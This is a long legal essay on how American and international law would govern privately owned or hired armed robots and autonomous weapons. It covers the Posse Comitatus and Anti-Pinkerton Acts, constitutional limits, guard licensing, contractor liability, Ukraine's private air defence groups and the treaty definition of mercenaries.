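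A related law, 10 U.S.C. 275, requires rules that bar "a member of" the armed forces from directly participating in searches and arrests, and a robot is not a member. A court that considered the Act's purpose could still treat an autonomous robot as a substitute for a soldier. Under the present wording, though, a police department that borrowed the robots and gave them all their orders would probably be acting lawfully.

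Human soldiers were a weak safeguard in Los Angeles. At a briefing on 7 June, an army official who had taught a course on the subject told commanders that the troops were not allowed to enforce the law, and everyone agreed. Commanders trained the troops to report violations, but no known report followed, even though the judge later found that the violations were systematic. One reason is that the troops' superiors had told them that the conduct was legal. With robots, somebody could permit the four forbidden functions by changing a settings file, and there would be no soldiers on the street to question the change, although the file would be better evidence than an oral instruction.

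A contractor might instead own the robots and run them for the army. Being a civilian does not always exempt someone from the limits. In *United States v. Dreyer* (2015), a civilian investigator for the navy searched computers across Washington State for child pornography. The Ninth Circuit held that he had broken rules extending the Act's limits to the navy, although it did not exclude his evidence. Unlike a contractor's staff, however, the investigator worked for the navy itself.

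Whether the Army would violate the Posse Comitatus Act by hiring a company's robots for police work would probably depend on who controls the robots. If an Army captain chooses which streets the robots close and whom they detain, he is taking a direct part in law enforcement, and whoever assigned him to the task is using part of the Army. If the company's employees make those decisions and the Army only pays the bill, the case for a violation is much weaker. A prosecutor might argue that the Army's contracting office is also part of the Army, but signing a contract is very different from executing the laws. The risk is that the Army could stay within the Act by supervising the robots less.

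The Act would not stop either kind of robot from guarding a military base. Courts allow activities whose main purpose is military, even when those activities incidentally help law enforcement, so a robot could detain an intruder at the gate and hand him over to the police.

### Robots hired by a civilian agency or a city

If the Department of Homeland Security rents the ten thousand humanoids to control crowds outside its offices, or a mayor hires the security company's thirty armed robots to patrol a shopping district, neither has used any part of the armed forces. The Act names particular military services and does not limit a civilian force's size, weapons or resemblance to an army.

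A court is unlikely to accept the argument that a fleet with military equipment and tactics is effectively an army, and that Congress wanted to keep armies out of civilian life. The statute lists the services it covers, which leaves little doubt about its scope, and the rule of lenity would favour the defendant in a doubtful case. Congress has also added services to the list when it wanted to cover them, most recently in 2021.

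A city therefore needs some other source of authority to use hired robots as police, but it does not need an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. State bans on private armies might apply, although most either cover only groups of people or exempt forces that act with official permission. Rules also bar federal agencies from contracting out inherently governmental functions. Congress aimed only one old statute directly at hired force, the Anti-Pinkerton Act.

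### Homestead and the Anti-Pinkerton Act

In 1892 the Carnegie Steel Company locked its workers out of its mill at Homestead, Pennsylvania, in a dispute over pay and the union. Its manager, Henry Clay Frick, hired about 300 guards from the Pinkerton detective agency, which did a large business supplying armed men to employers during strikes. The guards came up the river on two barges before dawn on 6 July. Workers and townspeople met them at the landing, and the two sides fought for most of the day. At least ten people died before the guards surrendered. The governor then sent in thousands of state militiamen.

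Both houses of Congress investigated. They left private employers to the states but used a spending law, passed on 3 March 1893, to stop the government from hiring such men itself. The current version, 5 U.S.C. § 3108, bars the federal government and the government of the District of Columbia from hiring "an individual employed by the Pinkerton Detective Agency, or similar organization". It sets no penalty and does not define "similar". Since it covers only those two governments, Los Angeles, the State of California or Carnegie could have hired the Pinkertons the next day.

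For decades officials worried that the Anti-Pinkerton Act prevented them from hiring ordinary detective agencies. A federal appeals court narrowed the Act in *United States ex rel. Weinberger v. Equifax* (1977). Weinberger had sued on the government's behalf to recover money it had paid Equifax, a company that sold background reports on people. He argued that Equifax was a "similar organization" because it investigated people, as the Pinkertons had. The court looked at what had alarmed Congress in 1892 and held that an organization is similar only if it offers "quasi-military armed forces for hire", so the Act did not cover Equifax.

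The federal spending watchdog, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), told agencies the next year that it agreed, and that a company does not become a quasi-military armed force merely by providing guards. The government's purchasing rules, in *37.109 Services of quasi-military armed forces*, now apply this reading even when "the guards are armed".

In 2006, GAO applied its reading of the Anti-Pinkerton Act to much more warlike work, when a bidder protested against two army requests for contractors in Iraq. One sought escorts for cargo convoys and specified how many armed vehicles should accompany the trucks. The other asked the contractor to propose the labour, weapons and equipment for internal security. Government Executive's *GAO* (2006) reports that GAO found neither request broke the Act. If armed convoy escorts in a war zone count as guard services, armed robots patrolling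 a federal warehouse surely do too.

### Whether a robot rental company is a hired army

Suppose a company offers federal agencies three hundred armed robots for use wherever there is unrest. The case for applying the Anti-Pinkerton Act starts with the service offered. The Pinkertons were objectionable because an employer could bring in a disciplined armed force from outside, with no loyalty to the town, and use it against the people there. Robots could be brought in faster, and software makes them more disciplined than any human force. The *Equifax* test depends on what an organisation offers for hire, and the phrase "armed forces" can describe machines as well as men.

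The purchasing rules also support this argument. They prohibit contracts with quasi-military organisations or their employees "regardless of the contract's character", so an agency could not avoid the ban by calling the deal an equipment lease.

The argument against applying the Act to robots starts with the word "individual". In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the word ordinarily means a human being. A robot is not an individual, and neither the rental company nor an agency that leases the robot employs it. The company's technicians are individuals, but they might never leave their own office. A judge who applied the text strictly could conclude that the purchasing rules go further than the Act, and that only Congress can extend the Act to machines.

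The Act's wording is awkward for human forces too, because an agency that hires a company does not usually become the employer of the company's guards. Courts and GAO have nevertheless treated the Act as covering contracts with companies. Given that, it would be strange to exempt a company because it had replaced its gunmen with autonomous armed robots. The better reading is that the Act covers a robot company if its business is supplying force against crowds or armed opponents, but not if it guards buildings.

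This reading would not cover most of the robots in the test cases. The security company with thirty armed robots sells guard services. The owner of the ten thousand humanoids rents out unarmed machines for everyday work, so it does not offer an armed force, even if an agency later uses them to push back a crowd. A company could also try to avoid the Act by describing three hundred combat robots as "mobile site protection", much as the agencies in Los Angeles learned to ask for "protection".

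Enforcement would also be haphazard. A losing bidder could protest, as in 2006, or a private person could try a lawsuit like Weinberger's. The Act would be of little direct use to a demonstrator injured by a hired robot, because it gives victims no right to compensation.

### When the Constitution binds a private owner

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and courts treat excessive force during an arrest as an unreasonable seizure. Like most of the Constitution, it restrains only governments. Under the state action doctrine, courts apply it to a private person or company when that person's or company's conduct is fairly attributable to the state.

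Government payment alone does not make a private company's conduct an act of the state. Courts mainly treat it as one when the company performs a function that only governments have traditionally performed, when officials jointly take part in the conduct, or when the state has given the company state coercive powers. In *Griffin v. Maryland* (1964), a guard at a private amusement park arrested Black visitors for refusing to leave. The county had made him a deputy sheriff, so the Supreme Court treated the arrests as acts of the state.

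In *Wade v. Byles* (1996), a guard from a security company hired to protect the lobbies of public housing in Chicago shot a man in one of them. A federal appeals court held that the guard was not a state actor, because he had few powers that an ordinary citizen lacked and could use them only in and around the lobby. A city that rented robots to guard a library at night could rely on this decision. If the city let the same robots stop, search and detain people on the street, the company would very likely become a state actor. The Constitution would not restrict a private warehouse's use of the robots unless the police took part.

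Once the Constitution applies, it limits force quite strictly. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), an officer had shot an unarmed 15-year-old running from a burglary, and the Supreme Court held that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe that he is dangerous. A robot working for the city would have to let such a burglar run rather than shoot him. Much of the law on police shootings also rests on the danger to the officer. A man who attacks a robot with a knife endangers nobody's life if no one else is nearby, so the robot would have no good reason to shoot him.

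Under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a judge asks whether force was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene. That test is hard to apply when no officer is there. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police put a lorry across a dark road, and a fleeing driver died when he hit it. The Court held that the roadblock had seized him, so officers can be responsible for force that they set up in advance. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Court told judges to consider the whole encounter, not only the moment of the shot. Together, *Brower* and *Barnes* would let a judge examine how the company programmed the robot and why the city sent it.

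A victim's ability to sue depends on which government hired the company. If a city or state did, the victim can sue under a federal statute, 42 U.S.C. 1983. Under that statute, a city is liable only when its own policy or custom caused the violation, and most courts apply the same rule to private companies. This rule often protects a company from paying for one guard's bad decision. Robots could make the victim's case easier, because a company that installs the same rules for using force in every machine has something close to a policy.

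If a federal agency hired the company, section 1983 usually does not apply. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to let a prisoner sue a private federal contractor for damages directly under the Constitution. Someone injured by the company would have to rely on ordinary state injury law, which also applies to a homeowner's sentry gun.

### Police robots and the campaign to restrict them

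Police departments own robots, so they do not always need a contractor. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five officers and then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police killed him by detonating about a pound of explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot, apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. An officer controlled the robot remotely, and a grand jury later declined to charge the officers involved. The case is good evidence that police can lawfully use a robot against an active killer when a human makes the decision, but it leaves open whether a machine may lawfully make that decision itself.

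California requires local elected officials to approve police use of military equipment, so San Francisco's supervisors considered a general policy on police robots in 2022. On 29 November they voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and officers had no better option. The police said they would fit the robots with explosives, not guns. Protests led the supervisors to reverse themselves a week later and send the question back to a committee, so no court had to rule on the policy.

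Campaigners now want state laws on armed police drones and robots. Guariglia argued on 30 November 2026 that no laws protect city residents from police who want to use them. This is largely right for ground robots but slightly too strong for drones, because North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, though it allows less lethal ones. A state that restricts police robots should also restrict those of companies working for the police. Otherwise, a department barred from arming its own robots might hire a company to use armed ones.

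### Human control rules in Congress

The defence bill before Congress would set rules for human control of autonomous weapons, but only for the armed forces. The draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase from an existing Pentagon directive that never clearly defined it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require systems to let a human supervise them, intervene and take manual control. Systems would also have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, one of several Democratic bills introduced around that time.

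A contractor running robots for the army would have these duties if its contract required them, but the homeowner, the warehouse guard company and a robot firm working for a city would not. The same company could therefore have to keep targeting records for a robot it supplied to the army but be free to delete them for an identical robot it rented to a mayor. Extending the record-keeping rule to private owners would be fairly cheap and would give judges the evidence they need to decide whether a robot's use of force was reasonable.

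## Private security companies and the force a state lets them use

The company guarding the warehouse complex in the second test case would usually need a state's permission to operate. Most governments license private guarding, and licence conditions are their main way of limiting the force that guard companies use. Legislators designed these systems for individual guards, who can be checked for a criminal record, required to pass a course and made to wear a name badge. The company has thirty armed robots, ten drones and one employee in a control room, so the regulator has very few people to license.

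### Licences for guards and their employers

A private guard in the United States usually has no more power to use force than any other citizen. The licence lets the guard protect people and property for pay. A few states give some private officers more power. North Carolina, for example, commissions company police, who work for private employers but can make arrests on their employers' property.

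Each state sets its own training standard. New York requires an eight-hour course before guards start work, 16 hours of on-the-job training, and a 47-hour firearms course for those who carry a gun. Some states have no statewide licence for unarmed guards.

Whether a company that uses only robots needs a licence depends on how the state defines the business. In California, the warehouse company would probably need one. Supplying a robot does not fit the part of the state's definition that covers anyone who supplies a watchman, guard "or other person" to protect property, but the definition also covers anyone who performs the service of a guard. New York defines a guard company as one that employs at least one guard. The control-room employee probably counts, because a guard's work under New York law includes watching for unlawful activity and reporting it. If software replaced that employee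 as well, the company might fall outside the state's licensing law.

Britain has a similar gap. The Private Security Industry Act 2001 requires individuals to hold a licence for what it calls "manned guarding", but the government never introduced compulsory licences for companies. The gap matters less in Britain because guards do not normally carry guns.

### The Montreux Document and the Code of Conduct

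International standards for private guards came out of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Dickinson reports in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* that the US government had more than 260,000 contractors there at the peak, and that contractors at times outnumbered its own troops. In 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 people in Nisour Square in Baghdad. A US jury convicted four of them in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

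Switzerland and the Red Cross led the talks that produced the Montreux Document on private security companies in September 2008. Seventeen states endorsed it at first, and more than fifty now do. The first part restates existing international law for states that hire these companies, states where they work and states where they are based. The second part recommends more than seventy good practices, such as checking a company's past conduct before licensing it. The document is not a treaty and creates no new obligations.

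The Montreux Document would cover a company that ran armed robots in a war zone, because its list of military and security services includes operating weapons systems. Its good practices are harder to apply to robots because many concern a company's "personnel", defined as persons who work for it. Under these practices, personnel should be trained in the rules on force, be individually identifiable, and fire only when necessary to defend themselves or others.

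In 2010, 58 companies signed the International Code of Conduct, promising to meet similar standards. An association in Geneva, controlled jointly by governments, companies and civil-society groups, has overseen the code since 2013. It certifies members, hears complaints and can expel a company. Expulsion hurts a company most when its customers require membership, as the US State Department has done for its main contracts to protect diplomats.

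Under the Code, a company must forbid its personnel to fire at people except to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or a grave crime that threatens life. This rule does not mention machines. If a member's robot shot a thief, the association would have to rely on the company's general commitment under the Code to respect human rights. Because of that commitment, it would be a poor defence for the company to say that none of its personnel had fired.

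### Stricter national laws and an unfinished UN text

A 2013 Swiss law, in force since 2015, requires security companies based in Switzerland that work abroad to join the Code and to tell the government about foreign work before starting it. The law bans them from taking a direct part in hostilities abroad and from providing services likely to support serious human rights violations.

The Swiss ban on fighting would be awkward to apply to robots. It forbids companies to recruit, train or provide *personnel* for hostilities, and forbids people who live in Switzerland and work for such companies to take part in them. A Geneva company that sent autonomous robots to a foreign war would send no personnel to the front. If one of its engineers set the robots' targets from Geneva, prosecutors could argue that the engineer was taking part in the hostilities. If the customer set the targets, the government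 would have to rely on its power to prohibit the service or on its export controls.

South Africa regulates guards at home more closely. The Private Security Industry Regulation Act of 2001 requires both companies and individual guards to register with a national authority. An applicant must be an adult, have completed the required training and have no recent conviction for a listed crime. A company can register only if its directors also qualify, a rule that would still apply if the company used robots instead of guards. A separate 1998 law requires government approval for military assistance abroad, including advice, training and support.

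In 2017 the United Nations Human Rights Council set up a working group of governments to draft a common framework for private military and security companies, leaving open whether it would be binding. The Council renewed the group for three years in 2020 and again in 2023, so its mandate was due to end in autumn 2026. Governments do not appear to have agreed on a final text. In 2010, UN experts on mercenaries had written a draft convention that counted unmanned flights among military services. That would cover an armed drone, but none of the drafts appears to contain a rule for a machine that selects its own targets.

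### Duties that nobody carries in a robot fleet

Most of the duties in these laws and codes fall on the guard. In the warehouse fleet, some would pass to the company or the control-room employee, and others would have nobody to carry them out.

| Duty | Human guard | Patrol fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The regulator checks the guard's criminal record | It can check the directors and the employee, but usually has no power to check the people who wrote the software |
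| Training | The guard passes a course and a shooting test | The employee can take the course, but no equivalent test exists for the software |
| Identification | The guard wears a badge | The company could number its robots, though few laws require it |
| Use of force | The guard judges whether force is necessary | Nobody makes that judgement at the time |
| Reporting | The guard reports a shooting, in California within seven days | The company can report from its logs, but there may be no witness |
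| Discipline | The regulator can revoke the guard's licence | The regulator can act against the company, but other companies can keep using the same software |

Losing some of these duties would not matter much. Regulators check guards' records partly because guards have keys to other people's buildings and might steal from them. A robot has no motive to steal, although a hacker or a dishonest engineer might use one to do so. The company can number its machines at little cost, and their logs may be more accurate than a guard's memory of a shooting.

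Judgement about force is much harder to replace. New York's 47-hour firearms course teaches guards when they may shoot as well as how. The control-room employee could take the course, but he does not approve each shot, and he may be watching thirty robots when one raises its gun. A regulator could require a human to approve every use of a firearm, which would make the robots remote-controlled, or limit how many robots one employee supervises, or do both. An inspector could check compliance with either rule, and neither would require a new theory of law.

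If legislators wanted to allow autonomous force, the regulator could license the software itself. The company would submit each version for testing against actors playing thieves, lost drivers and people who cannot hear a warning. A version that failed would lose its licence in every fleet that used it, which could work better than disciplining guards one at a time. But state guard regulators mostly process fingerprints and course certificates, and few could test targeting software without outside laboratories.

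Insurance is one requirement that needs little adaptation. California requires licensed guard companies to carry at least $1 million in liability coverage. An insurer would want to know how often the robots misidentify people before setting a price, and could refuse to cover an untested fleet. But insurers mostly care about what they might have to pay, so the requirement does little to protect people who are unlikely to sue.

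### What American contractors may do in war

The Pentagon hires companies for guarding, maintenance and intelligence, but US law reserves inherently governmental functions for government employees. The definition Congress adopted in 1998 covers any function "so intimately related to the public interest" that government employees must perform it. White House guidance from 2011 lists examples, including combat, the command of military forces, security work in direct support of combat, and security work in places where it is likely to turn into combat.

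An agency can still hire a company to guard a base or a convoy, and the Anti-Pinkerton Act adds little restriction because GAO does not treat such guards as a hired army. Using the same robot could therefore be lawful when it guards a supply depot but unlawful when it takes a combatant's place in an attack on a town. The limit applies to the agency that awards the contract, so a company does not commit a crime merely by accepting work that the agency should have kept.

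Contractors must also ask the military commander for permission before their personnel carry weapons, and they may use deadly force only in self-defence or to protect what the contract assigns to them. These rules, too, are written for armed employees. An officer could easily refuse to let a robot carry a gun, but might not notice that a maintenance contract gave a company control over when an army-owned gun fired.

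Dickinson explains how contractors come close to decisions about force without formally making them. A single 24-hour patrol by Predator or Reaper drones can need up to 350 people, many of them contractors. The US Air Force has said that contractors do not choose targets or fly drones during the targeting part of a mission. But they watch live video and often know the area better than the soldiers, so their analysis can "shade into decision-making". She cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report suggesting that a contractor watching drone footage in effect directed a Navy SEAL to a target.

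Automation can give a contractor influence over the use of force without any official having decided to allow it. The US Army hired Northrop Grumman to install and maintain a system that detects incoming rockets and mortar rounds and shoots them down. Human operators of such defensive systems often have only a moment to accept or reject the system's recommendation. If a contractor's technician lowers the threshold at which the software classifies an object as hostile, the technician changes what the gun will shoot at, even though the contract describes the work as maintenance.

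Dickinson's main concern is criminal responsibility. Like the philosopher Robert Sparrow, she thinks it would be hard to decide whom to blame if the Harpy, an Israeli drone that finds enemy radar and dives into it, killed many civilians. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of a subordinate's war crime, but the doctrine normally requires a subordinate who committed one. Contractors make the problem worse because they often work outside the military chain of command.

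The law professor Jens Ohlin argues that control over the system should matter more than whether a subordinate had criminal intent. Dickinson replies that control is hard to prove when many people and components contribute, and that even Ohlin's approach requires recklessness. Her argument is convincing for a large military operation in which each contractor sees only one part, but weaker for the warehouse, where one company chose the robots, the software and the number of staff.

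She also thinks contractors and drones make it easier for a president to use force without asking Congress. In the Balkans, contractors outnumbered US troops by about three to two, and official casualty figures leave out contractors. Government lawyers defending the 2011 air campaign in Libya compared it to the 1999 Kosovo campaign, in which the risk to American troops had been low. A force of hired robots would put fewer soldiers at risk and use fewer contractors, so a president could argue even more easily that an operation was too small to need a vote.

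### Suing a military contractor

Two decisions in 2026 changed when victims can sue military contractors in American courts. The first made it harder for foreigners to sue. CACI Premier Technology worked for the US military at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where detainees were tortured. Three survivors sued the company under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring some claims under international law. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*, the case began in 2008 with 20 claims, and two remained when a jury decided it in 2024. The jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages.

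The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026. In June, the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that the Statute does not support modern human rights claims (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I*). The Fourth Circuit then threw out the verdict on 28 August (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs had argued that torture was comparable to piracy, for which the Statute still allows suits, but the court rejected this and ordered the case dismissed (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Al Shimari, et al. v. CACI*). An Iraqi shot by an American company's robot would now need another basis for a claim, such as ordinary state injury law.

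The Supreme Court had made that other route easier in April with *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Fluor, a military contractor, had hired Ahmad Nayeb to work at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. In 2016 Nayeb carried out a suicide bombing there that severely injured a US soldier, Winston Hencely. Hencely sued Fluor, accusing it of supervising Nayeb carelessly. The Fourth Circuit blocked the suit because it arose from military operations in a war zone. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, in an opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas.

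Federal law protects the government from claims over combat activities, but the Court held that this exception does not cover contractors. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), the test is whether the government "required or authorized" the conduct. If it did neither, an injured person can sue under state law. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts and did not decide whether Fluor had been careless.

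The word "authorized" is hard to apply to an autonomous robot. Suppose the army rents a robot from a company to guard a base, and the robot shoots a cook carrying a metal tray. The company would say that the army authorized the shot by authorizing the robot to select targets. The cook would answer that the army authorized shots only at attackers, just as it authorized Fluor to supervise workers but not to do it badly. The cook has the better argument unless the army set the rule that caused the shot, for instance by ordering the robot to fire at anyone who crossed a line.

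The company might prefer to call the error a design defect. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a military helicopter's maker from a design claim. This defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the maker warned of dangers that only it knew about. The Supreme Court noted in *Hencely* that *Boyle* concerned a contract to supply equipment, not to perform services. A company that rents out robots and keeps adjusting their software does both. Courts should probably ask who chose the setting that led to the shot. If the army specified it precisely, *Boyle* may protect the company, but a vague instruction to "identify threats reliably" should not be enough.

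### Ukraine's private air defence

Ukraine has gone further than most states in letting companies use military weapons. On 19 November 2025 the Cabinet adopted Resolution No. 1506, which set up an experimental project that lets companies form air-defence groups. Russia regularly attacks Ukraine's power stations, factories and depots with Shahed drones, which carry explosives and crash into their targets. Hvylya's *Ukraine launches world's first private air defense* puts the number of critical infrastructure sites above 6,000, too many for the armed forces to protect at once.

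Operators of energy, transport, water and communications sites have priority, but other companies can also join. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Strengthening air defense* says these other companies may qualify if they already do security work or hold a permit to handle explosives or make ammunition. A company submits its proposed staff and equipment, and the ministry decides whether to authorise the group. Members must have medical clearance and no criminal record, and must pass a check by the Security Service of Ukraine. They then train under air force programmes. Joining does not exempt anyone from military call-up.

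The companies' air defense groups work under the regional air commands of the Ukrainian Air Force. The company and the military agree on the area, staff and equipment, but the air command assigns the targets (Бережная, *Частная ПВО в Украине*, 2026). A representative of Carmine Sky, one of the security companies, said that crews cannot fire unless the Ministry of Defence gives them a target and permission (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine lets companies build their own air defense*). The permission covers only "defined areas" and "specified times" (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *24 companies have already joined the private air defense initiative*, 2026).

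Companies can buy some weapons, and since March 2026 they have also been able to borrow weapons and ammunition from military depots if combat units are not using them. ArmyInform's *The government has strengthened the capabilities of private air-defense groups* (2026) explains that the air force decides what each company receives and replaces ammunition after the company documents its use. The loans last only as long as the experiment, so a company may have to return a borrowed machine gun while keeping a turret it bought. Ukraine will need a rule for those turrets when the war ends.

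Carmine Sky uses the Sky Sentinel, a turret with a heavy Browning machine gun. The turret finds and tracks a drone by itself, and an operator who may be hundreds of kilometres away confirms the order to fire. The operators include former couriers and taxi drivers, who train for two weeks to a month. Hvylya reports a hit rate of 85 per cent but does not give the number of attempts.

Used in this way, the turret is remote-controlled. But the U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) describes it as a $150,000 system able to "autonomously detect, track, and engage" drones. Human approval therefore seems to depend more on the rules and settings than on what the machine can do. Companies also use interceptor drones, which chase an attacking drone and destroy it. The ministry says that technology automates 95 per cent of the interception process, according to UNN's *Ukraine's Air Defense destroyed 59,000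 targets and repelled 25 strikes in May*. That figure does not show whether a person still approves the final strike.

The project has grown quickly, although few of its groups are fighting yet. By 21 July the ministry had authorised 54 companies, and groups had gone on duty 272 times and hit 38 targets, according to Sereda's *More than 50 companies in Ukraine have already joined*. By 14 October nearly 100 companies had joined and formed about 50 groups, but groups from only six companies were carrying out combat tasks. They had destroyed more than 60 targets in total. One new participant is the delivery company Nova Poshta. Its co-owner said in October that the company had shot down Shaheds but did not say how many, according to h.ua's *«Нова пошта» реалізувала приватну ППО та збила російські «Шахеди»* (2026).

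Sixty targets is a tiny share of the national effort. Ukraine reported destroying more than 59,000 aerial targets in May alone, though that may include many small drones near the front. The groups could still be worth their cost, because one drone can shut down a power station. A company deciding whether to buy a turret would want to know how many drones got past them, but the available figures do not show this.

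Yaroslav Filimonov, who founded the electronic-warfare company Kvertus, warned that private crews without access to the military's command system could hit friendly aircraft, and said it was unclear who would be liable. The state seems the more appropriate defendant if the air command assigned the wrong target, and the company if the crew fired outside its area. A turret that recorded the assigned target, the operator's approval and where it was aimed would help a court tell these cases apart.

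The operators also need a clear status under the law of war. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack while doing so and can face prosecution if captured. Defending a purely civilian site against an unlawful attack may not count as taking part, but the same crew might also protect a weapons factory. Ukraine could argue that the groups belong to its armed forces because they serve under air force command, although the ministry calls their members civilian employees. Ukrainian operators are not mercenaries under the treaty definition, which excludes nationals of a country that is fighting.

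The project shows that a state can let companies own and operate powerful automated weapons while keeping control of targets. It is weaker evidence for allowing private armed robots in peacetime, because the turrets fire at drones, which carry no people, and the air force already tracks much of what is in the sky. A warehouse company's robots would be choosing among people on the ground, with no military command to identify the attackers.

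### Russia's guards and America's ban

Russia has relied more on the guards at each site. Its law on fuel and energy facilities lets energy companies set up their own guard companies, and in February 2023 the government authorised the oil producer Gazprom Neft to do so. Legislation later that year let more kinds of guard stop drones over protected sites, including by damaging or destroying the drones. In November 2025 President Putin signed a law that lets the military call up reservists to protect such facilities, which suggests the guards alone were not enough.

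Guards authorized to use force against drones at a particular site can respond faster than guards who must wait for an air command to assign a target. But they also make more of the decision themselves, and they may not know what else is flying nearby. The risk of a mistake would grow if a company replaced them with an autonomous turret, because the turret might fire at every drone that entered its area.

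In the United States, a refinery owner who did the same would probably commit a federal crime. Deliberately damaging an aircraft carries up to 20 years in prison under 18 U.S.C. 32. It is also illegal for private owners to jam a drone's radio signal. The Browning gun on a Ukrainian turret would count as a machinegun, so an American company could not buy a new one for private use. An owner who shot down a drone that was about to drop a bomb could argue that it was necessary to save lives. That argument would be much harder for someone who left a turret to shoot at any drone, since most drones over a refinery are likely to be harmless.

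Congress has given counter-drone powers to public officials rather than private companies. A 2018 law let the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security disable or destroy threatening drones in certain cases, and in December 2025 Congress extended similar powers to trained state and local police. Owners of stadiums, power plants and other likely targets have asked for more protection, and some have asked for powers of their own.

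The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's draft *Counter-UAS Authority Security, Safety, and Reauthorization Act* (August 2025) takes a cautious approach to counter-drone powers. It recognises the owners of refineries, chemical plants, energy sites and amusement parks as "covered entities". It separates the programme for detecting and tracking drones from a "law enforcement pilot program" for stopping them, so the power to bring a drone down seems intended for police. The draft would also require the government to keep a list of approved counter-drone equipment. A system could be listed only after the FAA found that it was safe for other aircraft or that any danger was manageable.

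Company police could become a way around this division. If a state commissions a refinery's employees as police officers, those officers may ask for the same training and counter-drone powers as the local police. Congress or the agencies that certify the training would then have to decide whether an officer on a private payroll counts as law enforcement.

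## Mercenaries and privateers

Ukraine's turret operators fall outside the treaty definition of a mercenary because of their nationality, but a foreigner doing the same work might fall within it. All six conditions in the definition, including nationality, describe a human being, so a company that sends machines to a war may employ no mercenaries.

### The six conditions

The modern rules grew out of the wars of decolonisation in Africa, where foreigners fought for pay against independence movements and new governments. As Völkerrechtsblog recounts, the UN General Assembly condemned the practice as criminal in 1968, though without legal effect. States agreed on a definition when they negotiated Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions between 1974 and 1977. Article 47 of the Protocol, which the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) summarises, defines a mercenary as a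 person who:

1. is specially recruited, locally or abroad, to fight in an armed conflict
2. takes a direct part in the hostilities
3. is motivated essentially by private gain, and has been promised substantially more than the hiring side pays its own soldiers of similar rank and function
4. does not hold the nationality of any warring party or live in territory that one controls
5. does not belong to any warring party's armed forces
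6. has not been sent by another state on official duty as a member of its armed forces

A person must meet all six criteria to count as a mercenary. Völkerrechtsblog calls the definition "notoriously narrow" and says it excludes almost every well-known modern example. The historian Geoffrey Best also thought it was easy to escape.

Under Article 47 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a mercenary has no right to be a combatant or a prisoner of war. If captured, he can be tried for murder for killing enemy soldiers, even in circumstances where an ordinary soldier would have committed no crime. His captors must still treat him humanely and try him fairly. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law states that a competent tribunal must decide whether he is a mercenary, that Article 47 applies only to international armed conflicts, and that being a mercenary is not in itself a crime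 under humanitarian law or the Statute of the International Criminal Court. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and rejects Article 47.

### Two conventions that punish mercenaries

Two other treaties do create crimes. The Organisation of African Unity adopted a convention against mercenaries in 1977, and about thirty African states have joined it. The convention makes it a crime for anyone, including an association or a state, to organise, finance, equip or employ bands of mercenaries, but only if the aim is to use armed violence against self-determination or against the stability or territory of another state. A government that hires foreigners to fight its own rebels can therefore argue that it has not committed the crime.

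The UN's 1989 *International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries* makes those four activities offences. Its second definition of a mercenary covers people hired to join a planned act of violence meant to overthrow a government or break up a state, and can apply even when there is no war. The convention took effect in 2001 and, according to the United Nations' status list, had 37 parties in mid-2025. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and China have not joined, so it does not bind most of the states whose companies could supply a large robot force.

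Both conventions apply only when someone meets the definition of a mercenary. If nobody involved with a robot fleet does, the company that supplied the fleet has not recruited, financed or trained a mercenary.

### An autonomous fleet for hire

Suppose two countries are at war, and one rents three hundred autonomous combat robots from a company in a neutral country. An operator in the company's office, a citizen of the neutral country, assigns the robots an area and switches them on.

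| Condition | The robot | The distant operator |
|---|---|---|
| Specially recruited to fight | Someone built it, and nobody recruited it | Yes if the company hired him for this war, doubtful if he was already on its staff |
| Takes a direct part in hostilities | It does the damage, but it is not a person | Probably |
| Motivated by gain and paid far more than soldiers | It has no motive and no pay | Possibly, but his motive is hard to prove |
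| Not a national or resident | It has no nationality | Yes |
| Not in a party's armed forces | It could be army equipment, but not a member | Yes, unless the hiring army enlists him |
| Not sent by another state's forces | Yes, but this means little for a machine | Yes |

Only the operator could plausibly count as a mercenary, and the hiring country could easily avoid that by enlisting him for the length of the contract or putting one of its own soldiers at the console. The company would still supply the same three hundred robots, but without a mercenary to operate them.

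The owner is even further from meeting the definition of a mercenary. Nobody recruited him to fight, and his profit cannot sensibly be compared with a soldier's pay because no soldier has a similar function. A programmer who wrote the targeting software two years before the war was not recruited to fight in it either. If the company only sold the robots, it would be an arms dealer, restrained mainly by export law.

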